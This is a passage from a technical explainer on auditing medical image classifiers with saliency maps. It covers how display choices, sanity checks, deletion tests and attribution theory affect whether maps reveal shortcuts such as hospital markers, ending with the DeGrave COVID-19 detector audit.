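*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* demonstrates the problem on MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits. The article uses a version with a patch in the top left corner whose brightness indicates the digit. On a scale from 0 (black) to 255 (white), the brightness is 255 × y/9 for digit y, so the patch is black for a 0, dark grey (85) for a 3 and white for a 9. A network trained on these images classified more than 99% of them correctly, but it could have used the digit's shape, the patch or both.

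The article then shows two candidate explanations. One traces the outline of the digit, and the other, an expected gradients map with training images as references, highlights the corner. The outline comes from an edge detector followed by some blurring, which never runs the network and would draw the same outline for any network. Most people who saw only the two maps would find the outline more convincing, since people recognise digits by their shape. Removing the patch from the test images showed that the network relied heavily on it, so the expected gradients map was right.

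The article calls the example contrived. It works because the shortcut was added deliberately and could be removed. Nobody has a known correct answer for what a chest X-ray model relies on, and accurate photo classifiers with different designs can have very different maps, so there is no standard map to compare one with.

Even a correct map can mislead someone who looks at only a few images. If all ten digits are equally common, the patch's average brightness in the references is 127.5. Its brightness is 113 on a 4 and 142 on a 5, so the factor x_i − x′_i is small on average for these digits. The patch could therefore look unimportant on 4s and 5s even if the network relied on it for every digit.

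### How display choices change the picture

The same attributions can look like evidence for a shortcut or for sound reasoning, depending on how the auditor displays them. Suppose that in a map of 224 by 224 pixels, each of the 200 pixels in a marker has an attribution of 0.005 log odds, each of the 15,000 lung pixels has 0.0001, and all other pixels have zero. The marker then contributes 1.0 log odds in total and the lungs contribute 1.5. The table gives the brightness of each region as a percentage of the brightest possible value.

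| Display | Marker | Lungs |
|---|---|---|
| Scaled to the highest value | 100% | 2% |
| Capped at the 99th percentile | 100% | 100% |
| Coloured by percentile rank | 100% | 85% |
| Averaged in blocks of 32 by 32 pixels, then scaled | 100% | 10% |

In the first picture, the marker seems to be all that matters. In the second, the lungs are fully bright and a viewer could easily overlook the small marker. If the whole marker falls within one block, as in the last row, averaging spreads it over an area about five times its real size, so it may appear to cover part of the shoulder.

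All four pictures would look the same if every attribution were a thousand times smaller, because each display scales its colours to the map's own values. A film whose log odds barely differ from those of the references can therefore have as colourful a map as a film with a confident diagnosis.

A map of absolute values can hide evidence that a signed map would show. *Estimating Gender and Age from Brain Structural MRI of Children and Adolescents* uses absolute values because signed values are hard to turn into colours and absolute ones can give a clearer picture. But suppose one hospital's marker raises the log odds for pneumonia and another's lowers them. The two markers would look alike in a map of absolute values, while a signed map would show them in opposite colours, a strong hint that the model uses the hospital as a cue.

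A transparent overlay mixes the map's brightness with the radiograph's, so the same attribution looks brighter over bone than over lung. In a greyscale overlay at 50% opacity, an attribution with a brightness of 0.4 appears as 0.65 over bone of brightness 0.9, but as 0.25 over lung of brightness 0.1. The ribs also show through, so a shapeless patch of colour can seem to follow the anatomy. Displaying the map beside the radiograph avoids both effects.

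Smoothing can also make a map look better without making it more faithful to the model. *Explainable AI framework for skin lesion imaging based cancer detection* applies SmoothGrad with 50 noisy copies of each image and reports a 27.1% reduction in the variance of the attributions, which is a measure of noise rather than faithfulness. Its example is a melanoma whose brightest attributions lie around the central parts of the lesion.

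A reader who looks at just a few maps can also miss a problem. The Distill article shows maps for only four test photographs and acknowledges this limitation. If a tenth of a model's maps highlight a marker, four maps picked at random will include none of these 66% of the time.

### Why maps of the chest look anatomical

Many maps of chest X-rays trace the ribs, the heart and the diaphragm, which makes them look medically meaningful. A map can look like this even if the model has learned nothing, because expected gradients multiplies each gradient by x_i − x′_i, which contains the outlines of the chest.

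A linear model with random weights of similar size everywhere can produce a map that resembles a grainy radiograph. If a rib pixel has a brightness of 0.7 and a lung pixel beside it 0.45, while both average 0.5 in the references, their differences from the average are 0.2 and −0.05. In absolute values, rib pixels will then typically be four times as bright on the map as lung pixels. A blurred reference makes the outlines even stronger.

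A metal marker letter is very bright and has sharp edges, so an edge detector would highlight it on every film. A saliency map could do the same even if the model made little use of the letter. An auditor who dismisses highlighted ribs as an artefact should be equally cautious about treating a highlighted letter as evidence that the model relies on it.

Bright ribs on a saliency map may be an artefact, or the model may be relying on them, since bones contain real information about a patient's age. A reader cannot tell which by looking at the map. One way to check is to randomise the network's weights and see whether the outlines remain.

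### How often researchers rely on looking

Researchers in medical imaging still judge most saliency maps by eye. Bhati, Nahata and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for 3D Medical Imaging*, reviewed 32 studies of saliency methods for volumetric scans such as MRI and CT, published between 2018 and May 2026. Only four evaluated the maps quantitatively. The other 28 mainly relied on visual inspection or a comparison with known anatomy, or reported no separate evaluation. Bhati and colleagues did not count a model's accuracy as an evaluation of its map, because an accurate model can have a misleading map.

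Even the four quantitative studies did not all test faithfulness. Two changed the highlighted regions and measured the effect on the prediction. One measured how well the maps matched the location of the target, which tests plausibility. The fourth checked whether the map's values added up to the model's score, a property similar to completeness.

The review covers few chest studies and no ordinary radiographs, so its proportions may not hold for chest X-rays. It also raises a display problem for anyone auditing CT models. Of the 30 studies whose models processed a whole volume, 29 showed the map only as flat views, which can leave out highlighted regions. Three-dimensional renderings avoid this, but their appearance depends on the threshold, opacity and viewing angle.

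*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviews 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. X-rays were the most common type of image. In eight of the studies, one to three specialists checked the explanations visually. Another 13 used questionnaires about the explanations but didn't measure whether the explanations changed anyone's decisions.

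A saliency map can get high ratings in such questionnaires without being faithful to the model, or even being computed from it. Khan, Adams and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition*, asked 47 neurosurgeons to rate five kinds of explanation for a model that outlines structures during pituitary surgery. The team drew the saliency map in image-editing software because the survey was about preferences for types of display. The map had the lowest average satisfaction score, 3.62 out of 5, but respondents still gave it an average of 3.53 for showing how accurate the prediction was.

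### How clinicians fare with maps

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether maps help clinicians recognise a biased model. In an online survey, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants each read nine cases of acute respiratory failure, with symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each case, they judged whether the patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Two cases came without AI, six with a model's predictions and one with advice from a hypothetical colleague. The team randomly assigned 226 of the clinicians to see a heatmap with each prediction and 231 to see the prediction alone.

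Some of the predictions came from deliberately biased models. One of these gave patients aged 80 or over a high probability of pneumonia. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the team had trained this model to predict age but presented it as a pneumonia model. Its heatmap highlighted bones outside the lungs because low bone density is a sign of old age.

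Without AI, the clinicians were right in 73% of their assessments. The table shows how many percentage points their accuracy rose or fell with each kind of model.

| Model | Prediction alone | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heatmaps recovered only about a fifth of the accuracy lost to the biased models, and the trade publication Healthcare Dive notes that this improvement was not statistically significant. Most of the lost accuracy came from participants diagnosing diseases that the patients didn't have. Jabbour told The Hospitalist, a news outlet for hospital doctors, that the team meant the heatmaps to be obviously wrong and expected participants to notice.

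These results don't show whether the clinicians misread the heatmaps or saw the highlighted bones and trusted the prediction anyway. The participants were also diagnosing patients, not auditing a model. An auditor who compares many films and knows about shortcuts may do better. The study is stronger evidence against the common safety plan of deploying a biased model with heatmaps and expecting clinicians to catch its mistakes.

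In *Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation*, Jin, Fatehi and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of the map separately from that of the prediction. They asked 35 neurosurgeons and trainees to classify the tumour in each of 25 MRI scans as a glioblastoma or a less aggressive glioma, though six participants stopped before the end. For each scan, participants gave their own answer, a second answer after seeing the model's prediction, and a final answer after seeing a SmoothGrad map. The team had picked SmoothGrad from 16 methods because it scored best on tests of faithfulness.

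Average accuracy was 82.5% unaided, 87.7% with the prediction and 88.5% with the map as well. The last increase was not statistically significant (p = 0.35), and the model alone was right on 88% of the scans. Participants changed only 13 of 759 answers after seeing the map, nine of them correctly and four incorrectly. Separating the answers by whether the model was right gives a clearer view of what the map did:

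| | Correct unaided | Correct with prediction | Correct with prediction and map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model right (670 answers) | 576 | 612 | 616 |
| Model wrong (89 answers) | 50 | 42 | 43 |

When the model was wrong, seeing its prediction led participants to abandon eight correct answers, and seeing the map led to a net recovery of one. The study included only three misclassified scans, so it could not measure this effect precisely. Participants had also answered twice before they saw the map, which may have made them reluctant to change their answers again.

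Participants also rated the plausibility of each map, scoring from 0 to 10 how closely the highlighted area matched their own clinical judgement. They disagreed widely, with standard deviations of 2.4 to 3.0 for individual maps. A close match also did not guarantee a correct prediction. One map for an incorrect prediction averaged 6.7, while one for a correct prediction averaged 3.1. The researchers chose these examples to illustrate the possible combinations, and they question the recorded diagnosis of the scan with the incorrect prediction.

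The wider evidence is similar, although reviews can make it look more favourable. Ud Din and colleagues count 23 of 34 studies as showing that explanations improved clinical decisions. Their examples include the neurosurgeons' rise from 82.5% to 88.5%, most of which came from the prediction rather than the explanation. Only six studies explicitly tested whether explanations keep clinicians from accepting wrong predictions, and two of them found a benefit. Both used formats designed to make clinicians weigh alternatives, such as evidence for and against a diagnosis.

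The review also describes an experiment with 92 radiologists and 2,760 decisions, in which heatmaps did not reduce reliance on incorrect suggestions. The researchers had designed those heatmaps by hand, so the experiment tested how people use heatmaps, not how good any saliency method is. In another study, 27 ophthalmologists often overestimated how well they understood a model's outputs, so a viewer's confidence that they understand a map is also poor evidence that they do.

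### What looking is good for

Auditors should still look at maps, because a measurement covers only the regions they thought to define. A heart monitor lead, for example, would usually count as part of the thorax, but an auditor looking at the maps could notice it as a thin bright line across the chest. The auditor could then outline the leads as a separate region and measure that region too.

Looking at a map can also reveal faults in the method. The gaps in the killer whale map, for example, suggested a problem with the black reference. On chest films, a quick look might reveal that the software has flipped the map left to right, or that there is a bright line where the padding begins.

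Looking at an odd map isn't enough to tell what caused it. In the Distill article, the map for a photograph of a goldfinch highlights the green background. The network may use foliage to recognise the bird, or the black reference may exaggerate bright foliage. Replacing the background would test the first explanation, and changing the reference would test the second.

*Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)*, a guide for evaluating explanations in clinical software, recommends comparing true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives to find sources of bias. A marker that is bright on the maps for all four groups might be an artefact of the method, but one that is bright mainly for false positives suggests a specific shortcut to test.

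### Rules for a fair look

The auditor should choose films at random within each of these four groups and show every map, including the unremarkable ones. If a shortcut is visible in 10% of the maps, 30 random films have a 96% chance of including at least one that shows it. If it is visible in 1%, the auditor needs 299 films for a 95% chance.

All maps need the same signed colour scale in log odds, with a neutral colour at zero. Printing the total difference each map explains next to the map keeps a tiny effect from looking large. A single scale can hide either a small marker or faint attribution across the lungs, so it helps to show each map twice, with a wide and a narrow range, and to use the same two ranges for every film.

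Viewers should describe where the map is bright before they learn the prediction or the diagnosis. Asking them how good the map is would only measure how well it fits their expectations. At least two people should describe the map independently, given how much the neurosurgeons disagreed.

The auditor should also show viewers maps from a control model, without revealing which model produced each map. One possible control is a network of the same design trained on the same films with shuffled labels, so that the markers no longer predict the disease. The auditor should use the same reference images, number of samples and colour scale for both models. For each film, viewers see the two maps side by side and choose the one that highlights the marker more. If the model made no difference, they would pick the audited model's map about half the time, and the chance of picking it at least 15 times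 in 20 films would be only about 2%. If viewers can't tell the two models apart, the bright markers are no evidence that the audited model has learned a shortcut.

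## Testing whether a map follows the model

The control network with shuffled labels comes from one of two tests in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018). One test randomizes the network's weights, and the other trains a network on shuffled labels, which no longer match the images. A faithful map should depend on both the weights and the link between images and labels, so each test checks whether the map changes.

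### Randomising the weights

A network stores what it has learned in its weights. If a method produces nearly the same map after the auditor replaces those weights with random numbers, the map contains little information about what the network learned.

Adebayo and colleagues started at the output layer and randomised the weights of one block of layers after another until they reached the input. At each step, they compared the new map with the original. In a second version, they randomised a single layer at a time and left the rest intact. Their largest network was Inception v3, a photo classifier, which took 17 steps to randomise completely.

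The plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed when the weights did. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that sets negative values to zero on the way back through the network, gave almost the same map at every step. So did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies that map by the Grad-CAM map. Of all the methods in the study, these two also produced the maps that looked most like the output of an edge detector.

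The result for integrated gradients depended on how the team compared the maps. The maps still showed the shape of a bird after several blocks were randomised, and the rank correlation of the absolute values reflected this similarity. But the rank correlation of the signed values fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found the same drop on an Inception network after randomising only the last layer.

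Four pixels are enough to show how both results can be true. The attribution here is the difference from the reference times the gradient.

| Difference from reference | Gradient, trained | Gradient, random | Attribution, trained | Attribution, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 1 | −1 | 0.40 | −0.40 |
| 0.30 | −1 | −1 | −0.30 | −0.30 |
| 0.02 | 1 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 0.01 | −1 | 1 | −0.01 | 0.01 |

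The absolute values are identical, so their rank correlation is 1, while the signed values have a rank correlation of −0.2. The first column is the same for both networks, and it determines which pixels look bright when the sign is hidden, as happens with the ribs in an expected gradients map. An auditor who plans to publish absolute values should therefore test absolute values, even though signed values are more likely to pass.

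For the label test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained networks on them until the networks got more than 95% right. A network can do this only by memorising the images, and on new images these networks did no better than guessing. Their gradient and Grad-CAM maps differed from those of networks trained on the true labels. Many values in the integrated gradients maps changed sign, but the shape of the digit remained so clear that an analyst could mistake the map for a legitimate one.

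This control is harder to interpret with chest films because a network that memorises them may use any detail that distinguishes one film from another, including the position of a marker. A map that highlights the marker could therefore be accurate even though the network is useless.

### Why a faithful map can fail

*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* describes a case in which failing the weight test is the right result. Every digit image in the example has noise scattered over it, and the noise's intensity depends on the digit. A network trained on these images classifies more than 99% of them correctly, while an untrained network only guesses, yet their expected gradients maps look the same. The data was designed to produce this outcome, and the article recommends running such tests on unmodified images. A chest network that relied on a scanner's noise pattern might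 be a naturally occurring example.

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) shows that part of the original map should remain when only the top layers are randomised. If the lower layers don't respond to a pixel, no set of weights above them can make the output depend on it, so a faithful map gives that pixel a low value before and after randomisation. In their example, Binder and colleagues kept the first 12 layers of a photo classifier and randomised the rest. In both maps, the outlines of a fish and a golf flag had attribution, while water, skin and grass had little.

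Strong signals from the lower layers also tend to survive when the top layers are randomized. Suppose one group of features is at least ten times as active as another group of the same size, and random weights give the stronger group a positive total. By Binder and colleagues' formula, the weaker group's total then equals or exceeds it only about 3% of the time. A metal marker probably causes strong activity in the early layers, so it could stay bright on the map even after the top layers are randomized.

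Some networks have skip connections, which carry a signal past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer in such a network, the network's scores for 1,000 kinds of object stayed strongly correlated with the original scores. Because randomising the layer had barely changed the model, a saliency map that stayed nearly the same was accurate.

### Why a useless map can pass

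A map of random noise has no correlation with any other map, so it passes the weight test perfectly. Binder and colleagues prove this for the structural similarity index, a common measure that compares two images patch by patch. A noisy method therefore has an advantage over a clean one. If the trained and randomised maps have a correlation of 0.6, adding independent noise of equal variance to each map reduces the correlation to 0.3 and makes both maps worse.

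Expected gradients gives a noisy map when it uses too few samples, so the auditor should first compute the trained network's map twice with different random seeds. If those two maps have a correlation of 0.95 and the map of a randomised network has a correlation of 0.05 with either, the map clearly depends on the weights. If the trained network's two maps have a correlation of only 0.1, a correlation of 0.05 with the randomised network's map doesn't show that the map depends on the weights.

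Binder and colleagues also compared the weight randomisation test with a second test, in which they replaced the 30 highest-ranked patches of an image with blurred copies and measured how far the model's score fell. Guided backpropagation does badly on the randomisation test, but on the second test it and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation clearly beat plain gradients and integrated gradients. Binder and colleagues conclude that the randomisation test can detect whether randomising the weights has any effect on a map, but cannot rank two methods that both pass.

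Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, propose two changes to the randomisation test. The first averages the maps of slightly noisy copies of the image (they recommend 50) before comparing them, and randomises the layers from the bottom up. With this change, gradient-based methods looked worse than before. The largest gap in similarity between any two methods fell from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another, so noise had caused only a small part of the gap.

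Their second repair doesn't compare the two maps pixel by pixel. It randomises the whole network and measures how much more disordered the map becomes:

score = (disorder of the random network's map − disorder of the trained network's map) / disorder of the trained network's map

A map's disorder is the entropy of a histogram of its attribution values. It is low when nearly all pixels have similar values and high when the values are spread out. After the model's weights were fully randomised, none of the ten methods that Hedström and colleagues tested produced maps as disordered as random ones. No method was best on every task.

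A histogram shows how many pixels have each value but not where they are. If the trained network's map had a bright patch on the marker and the random network's map had an identical patch on the lung, the score would be zero, although the two maps would lead to opposite conclusions in an audit. An auditor who reports each region's share of the attribution can compare those shares instead. If the marker has 10% of the attribution for the trained network and between 8% and 12% for twenty networks with random weights, the 10% isn't evidence that training made the marker important.

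### Two chest X-ray networks pass

Chapagai and colleagues ran the weight test on Grad-CAM maps of 200 random NIH films. They first re-initialised the classification head, the final layer that turns features into scores. This reduced the average rank correlation with the original maps to 0.030 for their convolutional network and −0.125 for their vision transformer. When they also re-initialised the last block of layers, the averages were −0.006 and 0.154. They conclude that the maps depend on what the models learned.

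This test was easy for the convolutional network to pass because its Grad-CAM map takes its channel weights directly from the head. An average correlation near zero can also hide large correlations in single films, since 100 films at 0.6 and 100 at −0.6 average to zero. The study used expected gradients for other comparisons but did not test the method this way.

### Removing the pixels a map ranks highest

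An ablation test keeps the model fixed and changes the film. If a map correctly identifies the pixels that raise the log odds, replacing those pixels should lower the log odds quickly. The most common version is called deletion:

1. Rank the pixels by attribution, from highest to lowest.
2. Replace the first few per cent with a neutral value and run the model.
3. Replace the next few per cent and run it again, until no original pixels remain.
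4. Plot the output against the share of pixels replaced. A lower curve means a better ranking.

Insertion starts from an image made up entirely of replacement values and restores the highest-ranked pixels first. Here, a higher curve is better.

The Distill article used deletion to compare reference images on 1,000 photographs. It warns that the comparison was not quite fair, because every reference got the same number of samples, although single-colour ones need fewer.

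Deleting scattered pixels also removes little information, because the neighbours of a missing pixel nearly determine its value. The article therefore includes a test that removes one box around the map's centre of mass. In that test, all the references did about equally well, and only slightly better than random noise, possibly because photographs tend to have their subject in the middle. The test would be a poor choice for radiographs, because a map that highlighted both lungs equally would have its centre of mass near the spine, and the box would miss much of the highlighted area.

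### The replacement value decides the winner

The model with the dark-border shortcut, f = 3L − 5B, shows how much the test result depends on the replacement value. Its film has a lung brightness of 0.6 and a black border, so the log odds are 1.8. The table shows the log odds with neither pixel, one pixel and both pixels replaced.

| Replacement | Lung first | Border first |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 1.8, 0, 0 | 1.8, 1.8, 0 |
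| Average of the disease-negative films | 1.8, 1.5, −0.5 | 1.8, −0.2, −0.5 |

In a deletion test that replaces pixels with black, the map made with a black reference scores better, and that map ranks the lung first. When the test instead uses average values from disease-negative films, expected gradients with those films as references scores better, and it ranks the border first. In both cases, the better score goes to the map whose reference matches the replacement pixels. An auditor who chose the reference by running a deletion test with black pixels would therefore select the map that hides the model's reliance on the border.

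Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) prove a similar result for linear models in general in *Back to the Baseline*. If the test sets pixels to zero, the best possible rankings come from integrated gradients, gradient times input, occlusion and RISE, a method that hides random parts of the image. If the test adds uniform noise to the pixels instead, plain gradients and SmoothGrad are best. Setting a pixel to zero changes a linear model's output by the pixel's weight times its brightness. Adding noise changes the output on average by the weight times the noise's average. That average is the same for every pixel, so the ranking depends only on the weights.

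They found the same instability in real networks. For an ImageNet photo classifier, they scored more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 images and repeated the deletion test with 11 kinds of replacement, including noise, single colours, shuffled patches and images that keep only some of the original's spatial frequencies. The ranking of the methods changed substantially with the replacement, so a researcher could choose one that ranks a favoured method first.

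The insertion test gave much more stable rankings, but this was because it mostly measured how quickly each method brought the image close to the training data. Picard and colleagues measured the distance between the network's internal features for each partly restored image and those for the nearest training image. On average, 80% of a method's insertion score came from images that were far from the training data. Deletion begins with the intact image, and most of its score came from images that were still fairly close to the training data.

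A drop in the log odds is also hard to interpret. The test may have removed important evidence, or the output may have changed because the network was never trained on films with thousands of grey dots. Picard and colleagues found that the standard replacements that removed more information also made the images more unusual.

A generative model would fill the gaps more naturally, but it can put the shortcut back. Picard and colleagues describe a classifier that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. A faithful map ranks the snow first, so the test removes it, but the generator fills the hole with more snow. The classifier's output stays the same, so the faithful map gets a bad score. A generator trained on chest films might likewise restore a marker if it had learned that the removed corner usually contains one.

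For their own replacement, they optimise an image until the input to the network's last layer is zero, so that the image contains no evidence for any class. This removed information with less distortion than the other replacements, but the image differs for every network, and they tested it only on photographs.

### Retraining after the removal

The Distill article describes a method that Hooker and colleagues proposed to avoid testing a model on unfamiliar images. The researcher removes the highest-ranked pixels from both the training and test films, trains a new network on what remains and measures how much accuracy falls. Because the new network is trained on films with missing pixels, the fall should not be due to the gaps being unfamiliar. The method requires training the model several times.

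Correlated features can make a correct map fail this test. Suppose every film from one hospital has both a metal token and a printed code, and the network uses only the token, so a faithful map highlights the token. After the researcher removes the token from every film and retrains the network, the new network uses the code and does just as well, so the token appears not to have mattered. This result shows that the data contain a second cue for the hospital, but the auditor has to judge the original network, which still relies on the token.

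The holes may also reveal the label. If the maps highlight the corner mostly on positive films, most films with a hole in the corner are positive, and the new network can learn to predict the label from the hole. Removing the same region from every film avoids this, but the test then measures the importance of that region instead of checking how each map ranks pixels.

### Stability when the film changes slightly

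Other tests add a little noise to a film, shift it by a few pixels or rotate it slightly, and then compare the new map with the original. After a shift or rotation, the auditor has to realign the maps before comparing them. The auditor should also use the same reference images and values of α for both maps, since otherwise sampling noise would look like instability.

A map that changes when the film is altered may still be accurate, because the network may process the altered film differently. The auditor should therefore check whether the log odds changed too, although the network may have reached the same output from different pixels. High stability doesn't prove faithfulness either, since an edge detector would do well on such a test, as would a map that always highlighted the centre of the film.

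A test's result is easier to interpret if the test is designed so that the model's behaviour cannot change. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, describes such a test by Kindermans and colleagues, which shifts the input. Any change in the map is then unwanted.

Suppose a new archive stores every pixel 0.2 brighter, and an engineer adjusts the dark-border model to subtract 0.2 from each pixel first. The film is now (0.8, 0.2), and its log odds are still 1.8. With a black reference, the lung's attribution rises from 1.8 to 2.4 and the border's falls from 0 to −1.0, although the diagnosis has not changed. With disease-negative films from the same archive as references, the attributions remain 0.3 and 2.0, because the extra 0.2 cancels when expected gradients subtracts each reference from the film. Expected gradients therefore passes this test if the references go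 through the same processing as the film.

Chapagai and colleagues cite two studies in which several saliency methods failed tests of localisation, robustness and repeatability on medical images: *Assessing the Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* by Arun and colleagues (2021), and *Revisiting the Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI* by Zhang and colleagues (2024). Failures of localisation matter least for a shortcut audit, because they concern a map's plausibility rather than its faithfulness to the model.

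### Stability when the network is trained again

Two training runs on the same films with different random starting weights can produce networks that are equally accurate but rely on different cues. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove in *The Attribution Impossibility* that this limits any ranking of features by their overall importance. They want a ranking to have three properties. It should be faithful, meaning that it matches the model. It should be stable, so that retraining doesn't change it. And it should be complete, which here means that it puts every feature in order without ties. (This is a different property from the completeness of integrated gradients.)

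No ranking can be faithful, stable and complete if two features are interchangeable. Some training runs will produce a model that relies more on the first feature, and others will produce an equally good model that relies more on the second. A faithful ranking must put the feature each model relies on more first, so the order must differ between the two models, but a stable ranking must give both the same order. A complete ranking can't avoid this conflict by ranking the features as tied.

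Caraker and colleagues report unstable feature-importance rankings in 68% of 77 public data sets, mostly from models of tabular data rather than images. When features were interchangeable, retraining reversed their order up to half the time. They recommend averaging importance scores across at least 25 separately trained models and treating features as tied when the averages don't separate them.

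A metal token and a printed code from the same hospital are nearly interchangeable as cues to that hospital. In one training run, the token might get an attribution of 0.8 log odds and the code 0.2, and in the next, 0.3 and 0.7. Each map could be accurate for its own network. The two attributions add up to 1.0 in both runs, so summing the attributions of all the features that identify the hospital gives a more stable result than ranking those features.

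Averaging over retrained networks doesn't suit every audit. A hospital that has bought one trained network needs to know what that network relies on, and an average over 25 others could hide it. Retraining is useful for testing whether the training data tend to produce networks with the shortcut.

### What the theory permits

Completeness and the other axioms don't guarantee that path methods will find the important pixels. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) notes that many people consider methods with such axioms more reliable, but proves that these methods can do no better than guessing on some of the questions people use them for.

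The theorem applies to methods that satisfy the completeness axiom and are linear. A method is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of single-feature functions, it gives each feature the attribution that feature would get from its own function alone. Integrated gradients and SHAP meet both conditions. Expected gradients does too, because it has the same formula that Bilodeau and colleagues use for integrated gradients with a distribution of references.

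The auditor wants to know how the output responds when one feature changes within a certain distance of its present value, such as whether it rises or falls, or whether it changes at all. The auditor sees only the attributions and must choose between two possible answers. According to the theorem, no rule based on the attributions can guarantee a better than 50% chance of being right whichever answer is true, as long as the models under consideration are varied enough and the references include values outside that distance. Neural networks of ordinary size are varied enough, but linear models are not, and most attribution methods work for linear models.

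Models with one input show why. Let x be the brightness of a marker, with x = 1 in the film and x = 0 in the reference. All four models below output 0 at x = 0.

| Model | Output between x = 0 and x = 1 | Attribution | Slope near x = 1 | Output at x = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Rises steadily to 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| B | Rises to 1 at x = 0.5, then stays there | 1 | 0 | 1.0 |
| C | Rises to 1.5 at x = 0.5, then falls to 1 | 1 | −1 | 1.1 |
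| D | Rises to 0.5 at x = 0.5, then falls to 0 | 0 | −1 | 0.1 |

Completeness requires the attribution to equal the output at x = 1 minus the output at x = 0, regardless of the outputs in between. Models A, B and C therefore have the same attribution, but making the marker slightly brighter raises A's output, leaves B's unchanged and lowers C's. Model D has an attribution of zero, although its output responds to the marker. Bilodeau and colleagues conclude more generally that a positive attribution doesn't imply that increasing the feature increases the output, and that a zero attribution doesn't imply that the output is insensitive to the feature.

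Two models can also behave identically near the film but have different attributions. A model that matched A above x = 0.5 but output −2 at x = 0 would have an attribution of 3 instead of 1. The difference comes entirely from how the models respond to images unlike the one being audited.

In this example, the attribution does correctly measure how much the output would change if the marker took its reference value. With more than one feature, the attribution can differ from that change. In the model f = L × B with a black reference, each pixel had an attribution of 0.2, but setting either one to zero lowers the output by 0.4.

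The theorem describes the worst case over a large class of models, and training may rarely produce the worst ones. Bilodeau and colleagues partly address this by showing that the methods also fail on average for a family of polynomial models, and in experiments on eight standard data sets that include images. A map of a chest network may still be right, but trusting it requires support beyond the axioms, such as knowledge of the network or a direct test.

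The plain gradient is more reliable for very small changes, because it measures the slope at the film itself and doesn't depend on references. It would distinguish models A, B and C at once. But removing a marker is a large change, and saturation can make the gradient misleading for large changes, as it would in model B.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend first defining the question, such as whether a model uses a watermark on an X-ray to predict disease, and then running the model many times on inputs chosen to answer it. In the table, one extra run at x = 0.9 distinguishes all four models. For a real marker, the auditor can vary its brightness, replace it with the surrounding tissue or swap it for another hospital's marker, and record the log odds each time.

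## Confirming a suspected shortcut by editing the radiograph

In their audit of COVID-19 detectors, DeGrave and colleagues combined saliency maps with edits to the radiographs, such as swapping markers, and recorded the change in log odds. The numbers given here come from their 2020 preprint of the study, which Nature Machine Intelligence published in 2021.

### Two datasets and a drop at the other site

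Developers of COVID-19 detectors usually published instructions for building their models but not the trained models. DeGrave explains in Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* that the same instructions can produce different models because training involves chance. The team therefore built its own detectors in the style of the published ones and trained them on two datasets.

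Dataset I resembled the data behind many published detectors. It combined 112,120 COVID-negative films from the NIH with 408 films, 312 of them from patients with COVID-19, that an online repository had collected from scientific publications and websites. Dataset II was meant to be fairer, because all its films came from the Valencia region of Spain. One hospital supplied 96,270 negative films, and several hospitals supplied 1,596 positive ones.

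The main detector was DenseNet-121, a convolutional network that several published studies had also used. The team trained it on ordinary photographs, then replaced its last layer with one that had 15 outputs, one for COVID-19 and 14 for the findings in the NIH collection. They trained it five times on each dataset, with a different random split of the radiographs each time.

| Training data | AUC on new films from the same dataset | AUC on the other dataset |
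|---|---|---|
| Dataset I (NIH and online repository) | 0.992 | 0.76 |
| Dataset II (Valencia) | 0.995 | 0.70 |

The detectors lost 47% and 60% of their advantage over guessing (an AUC of 0.5) when tested on the other dataset. Collecting all the films in one region did not help.

The drop could have had other causes. Large networks might be more prone to learning shortcuts, but simpler models also did much worse on the other dataset. The label might also mean something different in each dataset. Films in scientific publications probably show clear signs of COVID-19, while the Valencian labels came from laboratory tests, so some of those patients may have had normal-looking lungs. When the team counted a Valencian film as positive only if a radiologist had also noted signs of the disease, the AUC still fell from 0.973 to 0.74.

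A good result at a new hospital would not have ruled out shortcuts either. Networks that the team trained to recognise a patient's sex or the projection still had an AUC of at least 0.949 on the other dataset, so a COVID-19 detector could use these cues in both places. The cues would help only if their association with COVID-19 ran in the same direction in both datasets. In Valencia, 58% of the positive films were AP, compared with 5% of the negative ones. In Dataset I, 26% of the positive films, which came from the online repository, were AP, compared with 40% of the negative ones, which came from the NIH. A detector that learned in Valencia to associate AP films with COVID-19 would therefore do worse on Dataset I.

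DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the detectors' performance came from recognising disease, because about half was lost at the other site and some of the remainder may come from shortcuts that both sites share. They do not estimate how much these shared shortcuts contribute.

### What the maps highlighted

The team computed expected gradients with COVID-negative training films as references. On some films the maps highlighted the lungs, where a detector should find evidence of COVID-19. They also frequently highlighted laterality markers, whose style differed between the positive and negative films, and arrows that had been drawn on images for publication. On one positive film the map was brightest in the bottom corners, and on another it highlighted only the diaphragm. Radiologists do not routinely use the image border, the diaphragm or the outline of the heart to look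 for COVID-19.

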